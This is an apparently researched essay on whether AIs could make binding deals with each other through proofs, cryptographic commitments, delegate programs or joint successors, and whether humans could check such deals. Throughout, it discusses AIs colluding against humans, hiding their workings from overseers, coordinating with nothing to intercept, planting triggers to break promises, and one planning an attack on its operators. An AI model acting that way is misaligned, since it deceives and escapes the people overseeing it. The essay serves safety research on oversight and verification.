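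The data centre's operators could run B's proof through the same checker that A uses. The checker would do the reasoning about code for them, which answers Yudkowsky's claim that people cannot join such agreements. The advantage of checking over finding may also extend beyond proofs. Christiano argues that in virtually every field of research and development, verifying something is much easier than producing it.

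This would give people a claim they can check, but no explanation. If A and B choose the claim, it may be of little use to anyone else. For example, a proof that B uses only its share of the processors does not cover how B treats people. People need some power over the AIs to get proofs of the claims they care about. Tegmark and Omohundro propose providing that power through hardware that runs only programs that come with a proof that they meet the required specification.

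The weakest premise is that people can state exactly what they want proved. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They class "don't drive humanity extinct" as a complex requirement and suggest starting with easier ones. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that part of the difficulty is modelling the world, because even with complete formal rules for the natural sciences, it would be hard to get models and data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about AI in the real world.

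Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that neural networks look too messy to verify easily. They propose letting networks discover useful algorithms and then having AI convert what the networks have learned into ordinary code. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because neural networks' special strength is in learning algorithms rather than running them. AI has improved greatly at writing proofs since 2023, as Duclaux and colleagues' project shows, but nobody has converted a frontier model into verified code. If someone did, people could try to read the code as well as check a claim about it, though they might find it too long to understand.

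### What would count for and against the view

The most direct test would be to train AIs to make their promises easy for other AIs to verify, without rewarding them for being understandable to people. Researchers could then measure whether people got better at predicting what those AIs do in new situations. An improvement would be good evidence for the view. If only other AIs improved, the arguments about clean designs and voluntary redesign would look much weaker.

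The shared-tools argument would gain support if the first method to verify a very large network also produced a description that helped people find flaws nobody had asked about. It would lose support if the method returned only "yes" or "no" after an enormous computation, or worked only on networks designed for it. The argument about checkers depends on whether people can write specifications that rule out the harms they care about. If AIs kept finding harmful actions that the specifications allowed, access to the checker would not help people much.

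The AI market could provide evidence about Dai's argument. If developers accepted slower or less capable systems in exchange for goals that other companies' AIs could inspect, that would suggest that competition rewards clean designs. The pressure he described would be weak if copies of a few opaque models did most AI work.

AIs might also become more transparent while people can still turn them off. That would fit Miller and colleagues' account, but it would be weak evidence about the long run, because the AIs might stop being transparent once they no longer needed people's trust.

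## The view that AIs would rely on proofs only machines can check

If people cannot use AIs' methods for verifying each other, AIs could keep reliable agreements for decades without their human overseers learning anything from those agreements. Yudkowsky expects people to be excluded from such agreements, and Gietelink Oldenziel describes the kind of proof the AIs might exchange.

### Yudkowsky's claim and its premises

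In point 34 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that people cannot take part in agreements between superintelligences, for example because they cannot reason reliably about the AIs' code. He makes the claim in a single sentence, but the conclusion needs four premises:

1. Superintelligences make binding agreements by reasoning about each other's code.
2. They reason about it reliably enough to stake something on the result.
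3. People cannot do the same, even with software to help them.
4. People have no other way to join, such as a promise backed by an institution that the AIs trust.

One commentator who shares Yudkowsky's conclusion conceded that the sentence would not convince anyone who didn't already believe it. The sentence states the third premise without an argument and leaves out the fourth.

A defender of the claim later gave an example of how the exclusion could happen. An AI binds itself never to use a dangerous new technology against anyone who can inspect its code to confirm the promise and who has verifiably made the same promise. People meet neither condition, so the promise does not protect them, though it may protect other AIs.

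The second condition raises a problem that better tools for reading AIs would not solve. A proof checker might let people verify an AI's promise, but the AI could not verify a person's promise in the same way, because people have no source code. So people could understand AIs and still be left out of their agreements.

People do have other ways of making promises credible. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post written partly in response to Yudkowsky, mentions that the Amish can negotiate lower medical fees because they can credibly promise not to sue. An Amish community will reliably expel a member who starts a lawsuit, so a hospital can trust the promise without knowing what any patient is thinking. People might similarly offer AIs promises backed by institutions. The post still predicts that AIs will cooperate more with each other than with people, because they will have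 better tools for it. But it says people may keep enough bargaining power to get some of their values into whatever goals the AIs agree to share.

The same post casts doubt on the second premise, at least for a while. AIs may be unsure whether others are showing them the code they actually run. Evolution also selected people heavily for the ability to model other people, whereas developers will probably select AIs for other skills. The author therefore thinks AIs of roughly human intelligence are unlikely to cooperate as closely as Yudkowsky describes. That could give people and AIs time to establish shared rules, though AIs that later became much stronger could negotiate new ones.

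### From a huge proof to a few spot checks

In *Proof of Collusion*, Gietelink Oldenziel proposes a form the AIs' evidence might take, though he warns that his arguments are not watertight. In the data centre example, A and B would first agree on the terms. B would then analyse its own network and produce a formal proof that it will keep to 40 per cent of the processors under the agreed conditions. He expects this proof to be massive because B's network is so complex. Next, B would convert the proof into a form that A can verify by reading small samples. Finally, B would hide the proof's contents, so that A learns that the promise holds but nothing else about how B makes decisions.

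Nobody yet knows how to carry out the self-analysis for a large network, but the later stages rely on established results in computer science. The conversion, for example, uses probabilistically checkable proofs.

Spot checks on an ordinary proof are nearly useless because one wrong line can invalidate the whole proof and is easy to miss. If one line in a million is wrong, a reader who checks 100 lines at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. A probabilistically checkable proof makes spot checks effective by spreading the information in each line across the whole text, so that an error in one place shows up almost everywhere.

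A simple example with curves shows how this can work. Suppose B wants to record three numbers. It finds the one curve of the form y = ax² + bx + c that has those heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, and writes down the curve's height at every whole number from 1 to 1,000. If B changes the first number, it gets a different curve. Two different curves of this form meet at most twice, and these two already meet at x = 2 and x = 3, so the other 998 heights all change. Comparing the two records at one random position would almost certainly reveal the difference. The full construction encodes an entire proof in a similar way, and adds tests that the encoding is sound and that the steps of the proof follow from one another. Each test reads only a few entries.

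In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that any formal proof can be rewritten so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen letters, however long the proof is. This result is known as the PCP theorem. A correct proof always passes the check. If the statement is false, any text that B writes to support it will fail at least half the time. After 20 independent rounds, the chance that a false statement passes every check is less than one in a million.

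The converted proof is longer than the original, but A saves work by reading only part of it. B must fix the text before A chooses where to look, or B could invent suitable letters as A asked for them. B can do this without sending the whole proof by using a cryptographic commitment, a short published string that fixes hidden data so that B cannot change it unnoticed. B publishes the string, then sends only the letters that A requests, along with evidence that they match it.

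Gietelink Oldenziel suggests hiding the proof's contents with zero-knowledge proofs or homomorphic encryption, which lets A run its checks on an encrypted proof. He also worries that an AI could plant a trigger in its own code that would make it break its promises under particular conditions, and that nobody could feasibly find the trigger. He suggests that A could retrain B to remove such triggers while the details of B's design stayed private. A valid proof that B would keep a promise in every situation would already rule out such a trigger, so retraining would matter mostly for promises that B could not fully prove.

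Computer scientists developed the compressed format partly to help weak readers check the work of strong ones. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, quote a 1991 paper's observation that with such a method "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers", even if their software is unreliable and nobody has tested their hardware. Compressing B's proof would make it even harder to read but would let an operator check it on a laptop.

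### Why AIs might want to hide their workings

An AI that shows another its full code also shows it where to attack, and may weaken its own bargaining position. Suppose B would accept 30 per cent of the processors rather than have no agreement. If A can find that limit in B's code, A will offer 30 per cent. If B instead proves only that it will keep whatever bargain they strike, A has to guess the limit, and B may get 40 per cent.

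*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) studies the same problem for human sellers. A buyer who knows what the seller believes about demand can often use the seller's best price to work out the seller's costs, which may be a trade secret. The traditional solution is to give the secret to a trusted go-between, but the go-between may leak it. The paper retells a story in which the poet Goethe wanted to find out how much a publisher would pay for one of his works. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher to make an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount without revealing how much more he would have paid.

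Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with cryptography. The seller first publishes numbers that fix the rules of the sale and prove that the rules have certain properties, such as that buyers cannot gain by lying about what they would pay. After the buyer states a value, the seller announces the outcome and proves that it follows from those rules. The seller never reveals the rules. These guarantees assume that some well-studied mathematical problems are hard to solve and that nobody has exceptional computing power, and even then there is a small chance that they fail.

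This is a serious problem for the hope that AIs will have to open themselves to inspection to make deals, because it lets a party bind itself to rules without showing them to anyone. But the buyers in the paper can verify everything they need with modest computing power. Human overseers could do the same with an AI seller, provided that it proved the properties they cared about.

AIs might also skip explanations because writing them takes effort. Once a checker has accepted B's proof, A has no use for a commentary that people can follow, and the commentary might reveal what B was trying to hide. This argument assumes that nobody with power over the agreement wants an explanation. If B's owner won't let it make deals without one, B has a reason to write it, and doing so may take little effort compared with producing the proof.

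### Whether AIs would side with each other

Even if people could check every proof, they might have no say in what the AIs agreed to prove. Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that AIs could side with each other despite having different goals, and without reading each other's code. He thinks deals based on code are plausible, but his conclusion doesn't depend on them.

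His main reason is that powerful parties communicate more with each other than with weak ones. He imagines a member of a pre-industrial tribe who offers local knowledge to one of two rival colonial nations in return for protection. The two nations meet many times between their meetings with the tribe. Each uses the offer as a talking point in other disputes until both know about it, and the rival then makes a better offer than the tribe could. The nations end up cooperating at the tribe's expense, even though they hate each other more than they hate the tribe.

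Ruthenis also argues that AIs would have no reason to add people to an agreement, since every extra party needs a share. If 20 AIs divided everything equally, each would get 5 per cent, and an equal share for humanity would cut that to about 4.8 per cent. People also could not easily confirm that a successor built by the AIs would respect human values, because they would first have to write those values into a specification.

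One commenter replied that colonial history mostly went the other way, with rival colonial powers racing and fighting each other and local peoples allying with one side or another. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised had ended up better off. The commenter answered that outcomes varied greatly. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and the choice of colonial ally seems to have mattered. But European powers that were often at war still divided much of Africa between them without fighting each other over most of it.

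Local peoples had bargaining power while the colonists were competing with each other and needed soldiers, guides or trade. They could use that power without reading the colonists' private letters, so these cases are better evidence about bargaining power than about legibility. The cases are also an imperfect guide to AI, because colonists and local peoples could learn each other's languages, but people may never learn to follow an exchange between superintelligences.

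Another commenter questioned whether AIs would talk to each other so much. Much existing software answers a short request and then keeps no memory of it. An AI used this way might not know who sent the request, and it could hardly carry on a long negotiation. The objection is weaker for AI agents that keep records and work together for days, so its strength depends on how developers choose to use their systems.

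### Understanding a proof, checking it and seeing it

People who hold this view often treat three claims as one: that people could not understand the AIs' proofs, that people could not check them, and that people would never see them.

The claim about understanding is the most plausible. A proof about billions of weights could easily be too long for anyone to read, and it might use concepts that people lack. Operators could still check that B will keep to its 40 per cent, but they could not use the proof to predict what B will do once the agreement ends.

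The claim about checking is much harder to defend for formal proofs, because the operators can run the same checker as A. But AIs might rely on less formal evidence. In point 35 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky allows for AIs that reason about "probability distributions" over each other's code, or estimates of what the code might be. A might study B for a long time and conclude that B is almost certainly reliable, without a proof that anyone could run through a checker. People would then have to trust A's judgement, so Yudkowsky's third premise is strongest where the AIs have no formal proof to exchange.

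If A and B exchange their proofs over an encrypted channel, the operators can't see the proofs to check them, however good their software is. Better interpretability would not help, but control of the data centre might, because the operators could refuse to run any agreement that came without a readable specification and a proof, much as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. B could comply with this rule and still hide from A the lowest share it would accept.

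### Evidence that would weaken the view

The claim about understanding would fail if proofs about large networks turned out to be reasonably short and to use ideas that people recognised. Researchers could also test whether AIs prefer hidden formats by letting them trade with each other and choose between a proof with an explanation, a bare proof and a hidden one, without rewarding them for pleasing people. The AIs might choose explanations for their own reasons. For instance, A and B could revise their agreement more easily after a cable failed in the data centre if each knew why the other's promise had held before.

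Yudkowsky's fourth premise would be hard to defend if capable AIs regularly made agreements with people who checked the AIs' promises by machine and backed their own promises with contracts or institutions. The view as a whole also assumes that AIs can prove things about their own networks. If even very capable AIs cannot do that, they will have no proofs to compress or hide and will need another way to make deals.

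## The view that AIs could make deals while staying opaque to everyone

Sceptics doubt that AIs will ever prove much about their own networks. If they are right, there will be few such proofs for people to try to read, and AIs that want deals will have to base them on something other than knowledge of each other's minds.

### Doubts that AIs can read each other

The comparison with brain scans comes from Paulson, who wrote the forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* A scan of a stranger's brain records it in detail, but nobody could use the scan to judge whether the stranger will repay a loan. Likewise, A could have all of B's weights and still be unable to predict whether B will keep to its share of the processors.

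In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), the programmer George Hotz writes that AIs will probably remain "inscrutable weight matrices" forever, and he welcomes this. He accepts that researchers have shown that a special class of simple programs can cooperate, but he is 99 per cent sure that two complex systems with limited time cannot do so in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He adds that source code is the last thing a negotiator would want to hand over.

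Hotz also argued that people rarely use formal languages such as Lean because it is harder to find programs in them, and that AIs would have the same difficulty. This argument looks weaker now that language-model agents have written most of the Lean code in Duclaux and colleagues' project. But that project proved things about short programs, and did not address Marcellino's concern that reasoning about learned weights may take too much computation.

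Even researchers who like the proof-based approach share some of this doubt. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies games between programs, asked Filan which programs anyone can really prove things about (Filan, 2026, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*). Filan suggested that the proofs stand in for well-founded beliefs that fall short of proof. He hoped that something like Löb's theorem would hold for such beliefs, but did not know whether it does.

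One reply to the sceptics is that computers differ from brains in relevant ways. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, a 2023 game theory paper, suggests that computer systems could be much better than people at making their inner workings legible to others. An AI might be able to redesign itself before a negotiation, which people cannot do. Adele Lopez, answering Paulson, expects sufficiently intelligent AIs to see what they would gain from coordination and to overcome the obstacles, perhaps by solving interpretability. Her answer explains why AIs would want a method and could search for one, but it doesn't show that a workable method exists.

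Mutual opacity would not necessarily protect people either. Daniel Kokotajlo, another respondent, pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro conquered large territories while fighting other Spaniards. Paulson agreed that AIs could disempower people without being especially good at coordinating.

### How delegates would strike a deal

In an online discussion of Hotz's debate, one commenter proposed a deal that would work even if Hotz is right about weights. Each party writes a small program, its delegate, to negotiate for it. The delegates run in a closed computing environment, where they read each other's code and settle on terms. Only the terms leave the environment, so neither party sees the other's delegate, and the parties themselves can stay opaque. Both have a reason to write delegates that are faithful and easy to analyse, because a delegate that nobody can analyse will not get a deal.

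People already use automated delegates, though not ones that read each other's code. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) gives the examples of advertisers who use automated bidders and users who hand tasks to language-model agents.

In the data centre, A and B would remain neural networks, and each might submit a delegate forty lines long. In *To Boldly Code*, a story about two parties named Alice and Bob, each party gives its delegate a rule for scoring possible joint plans. More simply, A could tell its delegate to accept no less than 50 per cent of the processors, and B could tell its delegate to accept no less than 30 per cent. If both delegates follow a rule of dividing the remaining 20 per cent equally, A gets 60 per cent and B gets 40.

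The environment announces only "60/40", but A knows that this gives it 10 points more than its minimum. If A also knows the rule, it can work out that B would have settled for 30. B can protect itself by overstating its minimum. If it tells its delegate to demand at least 36 per cent, the surplus shrinks to 14 and the split becomes 57/43. A delegate can therefore be perfectly legible and still pass on a false statement from its principal.

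Each delegate then has to decide whether to commit to the terms. Oesterheld describes a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will cooperate". When two such programs differ only in spacing or other trivial details, the two halves of that sentence are equivalent, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem and is easy enough for a person to follow.

Delegates could also simulate each other instead of proving anything. To stop the simulations from going on forever, each delegate could cooperate without simulating the other on a random 5 per cent of occasions, and otherwise simulate the other and copy its answer. The chain of simulations would then end after about 20 steps on average, and the answer at the end would pass back up the chain. However, a delegate that always defects could exploit the other delegate 5 per cent of the time.

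Such deals can still be unfair. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Oesterheld uses, each player either takes 1 for itself or gives the other player 3. Suppose the first player is a program that cooperates 60 per cent of the time and will defect permanently unless the second always cooperates. The first player then averages 3.4 and the second 1.8. The arrangement is stable because the second player would get only 1 by refusing.

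Delegates can also be incompatible. A's might give A all the processors for 36 minutes of each hour, while B's divides the processors themselves. Both follow the 60/40 split, but they would still conflict. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, observe that an agent's performance often depends on which agents other parties have chosen, and they argue for mediating those choices. If the data centre's operators acted as mediator, they would have a chance to read both delegates before the deal.

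Without that opportunity, they might see very little. In *To Boldly Code*, the delegates coordinate without exchanging messages, so an overseer has nothing to intercept. Each delegate works through the same calculation alone, which limits them to what the one with less computing power can manage. If they communicated, they could share the work.

### People as parties to the deal

The commenter who proposed delegates says that people could follow the same protocol, and that it would improve on negotiating contracts in person. A person has no source code for an AI to inspect, but can still join agreements based on reading code by submitting a forty-line program, just as B can. The commenter suggests that a company's formal bylaws could serve the same purpose as the program. Oesterheld likewise compares a government's rule against negotiating with terrorists to a line in the country's source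 code.

*Agenda*, a proposal for trade between people and AIs whose goals conflict with theirs, applies the idea to an AI and its developers. The AI may need to reveal what it could do against the developers, and they may need to reveal their security measures, so each side sends a trusted delegate into a "negotiation box". The delegates' conclusion becomes public, and the box and the delegates' memories are then destroyed. Because the AI might suspect a trap, the proposal recommends that developers publicly promise never to use a fake box and build a record of keeping that promise.

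The delegates in this proposal are AIs themselves, so they could be as hard to read as their principals. Destroying their memories would also deny later investigators the record of how they reached the deal. People could be full parties to such an agreement and still understand little of the negotiation.

### When the principal ignores its delegate

Stiennon objects in *Proof of Collusion* that an AI can show a cooperative program and then act on something else. This objection applies fully to delegates. Cryptography can show that an AI possesses a program with certain properties, but cooperation also requires proof that the program and the AI are the same agent.

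In the data centre, B's delegate could agree to 60/40 and pass every check, and B's network could then take the processors anyway.

B has to show that its delegate's decision will bind it. It cannot do this by proving that the two are identical, because a delegate is separate from its principal by design. The commenter who proposed delegates concedes that the main difficulty is getting all sides to expect that everyone will respect the result. An opponent predicted that AIs would send delegates that didn't know their principals' true goals, and that the AIs would extract as much as possible and defect later. Inspecting such a delegate would not reveal the plan. The commenter replied that lying about whether one will respect a result only starts another wasteful conflict, which the parties could also agree to avoid. This is circular, because that agreement would also need a way to bind the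 parties.

Economists have studied a similar gap between human delegates and the people who hire them. In *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, Koçkesen and Ok (2002) find that one party may hire a delegate for purely strategic reasons under a contract that the other party cannot see. Delegation can therefore be worthwhile for the party that delegates even when its instructions are hidden, but this does not reassure the other side.

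### Binding the principal

Dai proposed that A and B could build a joint successor using a method he calls "secure joint construction". They would bargain until they agreed on a decision procedure, and each would then monitor the building of a machine that follows it. Both would hand over their resources to the new machine and shut down, so neither would be left to ignore the deal.

A human who watched A and B build the machine would learn the agreed procedure and could keep a full record of the construction. If the machine runs a short program, the observer could predict what it will do. If it is a newly trained network, the observer would know how A and B trained it but not what it had learned, and A and B might not know either. The observer would learn little about A and B beyond the compromise they accepted, and would not see whether B was building a second machine elsewhere, which is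 one way critics thought an AI could cheat.

A chip can report which program it has loaded by computing a short fingerprint of the program and signing it with a secret key that ordinary software cannot read. Phones use a similar method to authenticate themselves. Party A would compare the signed fingerprint with that of the delegate it had examined. The chip's report might still be false, so Stiennon would audit the factories, use secure boot, which checks software as the machine starts, and use probabilistically checkable proofs about the chip's design.

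Another proposal relies on timing. A writes code that takes 10 seconds to run on a known type of chip and sends it to B's machine. If the answer comes back in 10.5 seconds and the fastest known simulation of that chip would need 20, A can conclude that the code ran on a real chip. The test fails if B has a faster simulator that A doesn't know about.

A human observer would learn from the fingerprint which program is running on that chip. This is useful if the observer also has the program and can read it, but the observer could not use a fingerprint of B's weights to tell what B intends or whether another program is running on another machine. People have an advantage as long as they make the chips, because they can decide what the hardware reports and to whom.

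B's intentions matter less if B cannot act on them. The operators could let only the delegates assign processors, so B's network would have to request capacity like any other user. *Agenda* recommends similar measures, including escrow, in which a third party holds assets until both sides have kept their promises.

Each party may hesitate to hand over control before the other does. Dai solves this by writing the joint program so that neither loses by going first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, where mutual cooperation gives each side 2 and mutual defection gives each side 1, the program cooperates only if both sides have handed over control. If only A has, the program defects on A's behalf, so A gets at least 1, as it would have without a deal. B gets at most 1, so it does better to hand over control too and get 2.

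This arrangement would show a human observer more about what happens than any other, but less about why. The operators could compare every allocation with the agreed terms, but the records would look the same whether B was honest or unable to cheat. The method also works only for things that a program can control, such as processors, money or passwords, which excludes B's honesty. A sufficiently capable B might also break into the system and take the processors back.

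### A legible deal between illegible minds

If delegates work, people might understand every line of the agreement between A and B without understanding either AI. They could predict how the processors would be divided after a power cut, but not what B would do with its 40 per cent. B could use its share to plan an attack on the operators while keeping its promise to A.

Even the agreement might not stay readable to people. A delegate that divides one resource between two parties can be short, but one that handles thousands of resources and emergencies might need millions of lines of code. A has a reason to insist on a delegate it can analyse, but that delegate may still be far too long for a person to follow. The operators could set a stricter limit by refusing to give control of the processors to any program their own staff cannot follow.

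This view would gain support if AIs came to trade widely through escrow and small contract programs while attempts to verify large networks kept failing. Researchers could also test it by letting AIs choose whether to earn each other's trust by opening their weights to inspection or by giving a simple program control of what they had promised. If the AIs consistently chose the program, that would favour the view, especially if they had capable tools for inspecting weights. Reliable agreements about things no such program can control, such as honesty in future conversations, would count against the view, because the AIs would need some other reason to trust each other.

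## Does a proof about a neural network contain an explanation people can follow?

Whether AIs' proofs would help people understand the AIs depends on what a proof about an AI's network has to contain. A short proof may have to use an explanation of how the network works, which people could then follow too. Or a proof might be valid, and even short, without containing anything a person would recognise as a reason. Researchers have begun to test this, mostly on very small networks.

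### How to prove something about a network

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, which the research group released in January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks that perform simple tasks. One of them has two neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers, one after the other, and picks the smaller. The researchers also built a version by hand that never makes a mistake. Call the first number x and the second y. The hand-built network works in three steps:

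1. After reading x, neuron 1 holds x and neuron 2 holds −x, except that any negative value becomes 0.
2. After reading y, neuron 1 takes y, subtracts its own old value and adds neuron 2's old value. Neuron 2 computes the exact opposite. Negative totals again become 0.
3. The network's score is neuron 1 minus neuron 2. A positive score means that x is smaller.

For 3 and 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number, then 2 and 0 after the second. The score is 2, so the network correctly picks the 3.

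The crudest way to prove that the network is always right is to run it on every possible input. If x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 9, this takes 100 runs. With ten such numbers as input, it would take ten billion runs.

Verification software can cover many inputs at once by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose x lies between 1 and 2, and y between 3 and 4. Neuron 1 first holds a value between 1 and 2, and neuron 2 holds 0. After the network reads y, neuron 1 holds at least 3 − 2 = 1 and at most 4 − 1 = 3, while neuron 2 still holds 0. So the score is between 1 and 3, which proves that the network is right for infinitely many inputs.

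Recording only ranges can also lose information. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10 and y is always x + 1, so the score, y − x, is always 1. If the software records only that x is between 0 and 10 and y is between 1 and 11, it has to allow for x = 10 and y = 1, and can prove only that the score is between −9 and 11. It can narrow this range by cutting the range of x into 20 equal pieces and handling each separately, which proves that the score is between 0.5 and 1.5. With ten independent numbers and 20 pieces for each, it would have about ten trillion combinations to handle.

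A proof that uses the network's mechanism avoids all this. After step 1, neuron 1 minus neuron 2 equals x, whether x is positive or negative. Step 2 therefore computes y − x in neuron 1 and x − y in neuron 2. One of these is negative and becomes 0, so the score is always y − x. The proof is a few lines long, covers every input, and also explains why the network works.

### Why the cost explodes

Training rarely produces anything this tidy. The trained version of the same network gets about one in 13,000 inputs wrong. To explain that rate, the researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions and checked each one. Within a region, each neuron is either always on (passing its total along) or always off (outputting 0), so the network behaves like a simple formula.

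The number of possible on-off patterns doubles for each neuron at each step. Two neurons reading two numbers have at most 2⁴ = 16 patterns. The next network the researchers studied has 32 weights, and its four neurons reading three numbers have up to 2¹² = 4,096. A network with 432 weights, whose 16 neurons read ten numbers, has up to 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸. Many of those patterns can never occur, but the number that can occur still grows exponentially with depth.

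The Alignment Research Center more or less understands the 32-weight network, after using its approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The researchers put substantial effort into the 432-weight network but could not fully explain it. They worked out what five of its neurons do, including one that roughly keeps track of the largest number so far. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to separate in this way. The network is right 95.3 per cent of the time, but nobody has been able to derive that figure from its weights as efficiently as by running it on random inputs.

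### Testing whether short proofs need understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test of the link between proofs and explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could compare compact proofs with checking every input.

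The researchers first reverse-engineered one network and found that it attends more to larger numbers, then copies the number it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 40 times as much as 47. The other 150 networks worked the same way. The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies that used this mechanism to different degrees. Each strategy produced a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy.

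| Proof strategy | Operations needed | Accuracy guaranteed | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without one technique for limiting error | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

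The 34-million-operation proof reduces the number of inputs to check. The researchers proved that if such a network is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs related to them. The shortest proofs check even fewer cases and assume the worst about the rest. For example, because much smaller numbers get little attention, these proofs treat all of those numbers together.

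The last column counts the values that someone would still have to measure to describe the network fully, assuming the proof is right about its structure. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values to measure. Among proofs of equal length, the guarantee was usually stronger for networks that matched the assumed mechanism more closely. The researchers failed to shorten the part of the proof about copying, partly, they thought, because they did not understand how the weights do the copying.

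These results partly support the optimistic view. People discovered the mechanism first and then used it to write the proofs, so the experiment shows that human understanding can shorten a proof. It does not show that a short proof found by a machine must contain something people can understand. The researchers measured understanding by counting values and did not test whether reading a proof helped anyone predict the network's behavior. They also report that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

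The short proofs also came with weak guarantees. A would hardly give up its chance to seize processors because of a proof that B keeps its promises at least 70 per cent of the time. For a network this small, A could check every input instead, since a modern AI chip can perform 140 trillion operations in seconds. That is hopeless for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts that are only ten words or fragments long, so any proof about such a model would have to take shortcuts.

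The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "structureless" error. A mechanism describes the weights only approximately and leaves small differences that look like noise. Suppose there are 100 of these differences, each adding or subtracting 0.01. If the signs are random, the differences mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof that doesn't use any information about the signs has to allow for a total of 1, and later layers can multiply the excess. When the researchers simplified three parts of the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect there is often no short reason, at least none that people could follow, why such errors don't build up. If so, a strong proof about a large network might contain a readable mechanism along with an enormous amount of unreadable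 detail about the errors.

### From toy networks to language models

Later work has confirmed part of this result and run into the same obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a 2025 study of networks that had learned operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. In that study, a more detailed account of how the networks worked gave a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade explanations of networks in general, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity.

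In these studies, people had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe activity in all of the first network's layers using a single list of features. In principle, one general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof. The researchers tried this on a 33-million-weight model that writes simple children's stories. They got a meaningful guarantee for a single layer, but the errors were too large to get one for the whole model.

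Much of the error came from interactions between features, because a proof that treats features one at a time has to allow for every interaction it leaves out. The researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for interactions. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved about 60 per cent of a layer's performance, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty. The change made the description both simpler and easier to use in a proof, as an optimist would hope, although the model itself stayed the same.

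Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied language models from five families, the largest with about two billion weights. Researchers often interpret such models through a stand-in, a simpler network that copies part of the model's calculation using features with readable labels. In one example, slightly rewording a request about growing a pathogen changes the features so that they indicate "culture" in the sense of workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on them would let the request through. In one stand-in for GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym changed most of the 20 strongest features in the worst-affected layer.

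The two researchers then used the range method to calculate a limit on how far a stand-in can differ from the model. They enclosed the possible synonyms for each word in a single region and calculated the largest error possible within it. They did this one layer at a time, because the verification software can't yet handle a whole model. When they retrained a GPT-2 stand-in to be easier to verify, the guaranteed limit on its error fell by about 90 per cent, and the average number of active features fell by 81 per cent, to about 14.

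So making the stand-in easier for a machine to verify also gave people a shorter list to read. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to survive a rewording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this largely to the model, which predicted a different next word after 21 per cent of the single-synonym changes, and a faithful explanation will reflect that sensitivity.

### Explanations that no person needs to understand

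The Alignment Research Center helped fund the work by Gross and colleagues but drew a different lesson from it. The center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks because proving that something has no structure is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though mathematicians expect this because they know of no pattern that would make zeros more or less common.

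The group therefore looks for "heuristic explanations", in which researchers assume there is no pattern until someone points one out. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, this approach estimated the accuracy much more closely than the proofs did, because it approximates the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case. However, an estimate can be wrong if a pattern goes unnoticed.

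The researchers measure how good an explanation is by how much surprise it leaves. One of their examples is a circuit of simple logic gates that has eight on-off inputs and always outputs "true". Without an explanation, getting "true" for each of the 256 possible inputs is a separate coincidence, which adds up to 256 bits of surprise. But one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other half, and the last gate outputs "true" if either half does. Noticing that pattern counts as 23 bits of surprise and leaves nothing else to explain.

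A person can easily follow that explanation, but the Alignment Research Center doesn't expect this to hold for large networks. According to its paper *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use it to answer questions about the network.

The aim is to find out how often a network would do something catastrophic, even if it never does so in testing. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent things to go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. It would take about 10¹⁸ random tests to see it happen. An algorithm that took the three causes into account could estimate the probability of each separately with a million tests and multiply the results. The operators of the data centre could use such an algorithm to estimate how often B would break its promises, but they would get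 no explanation of why.

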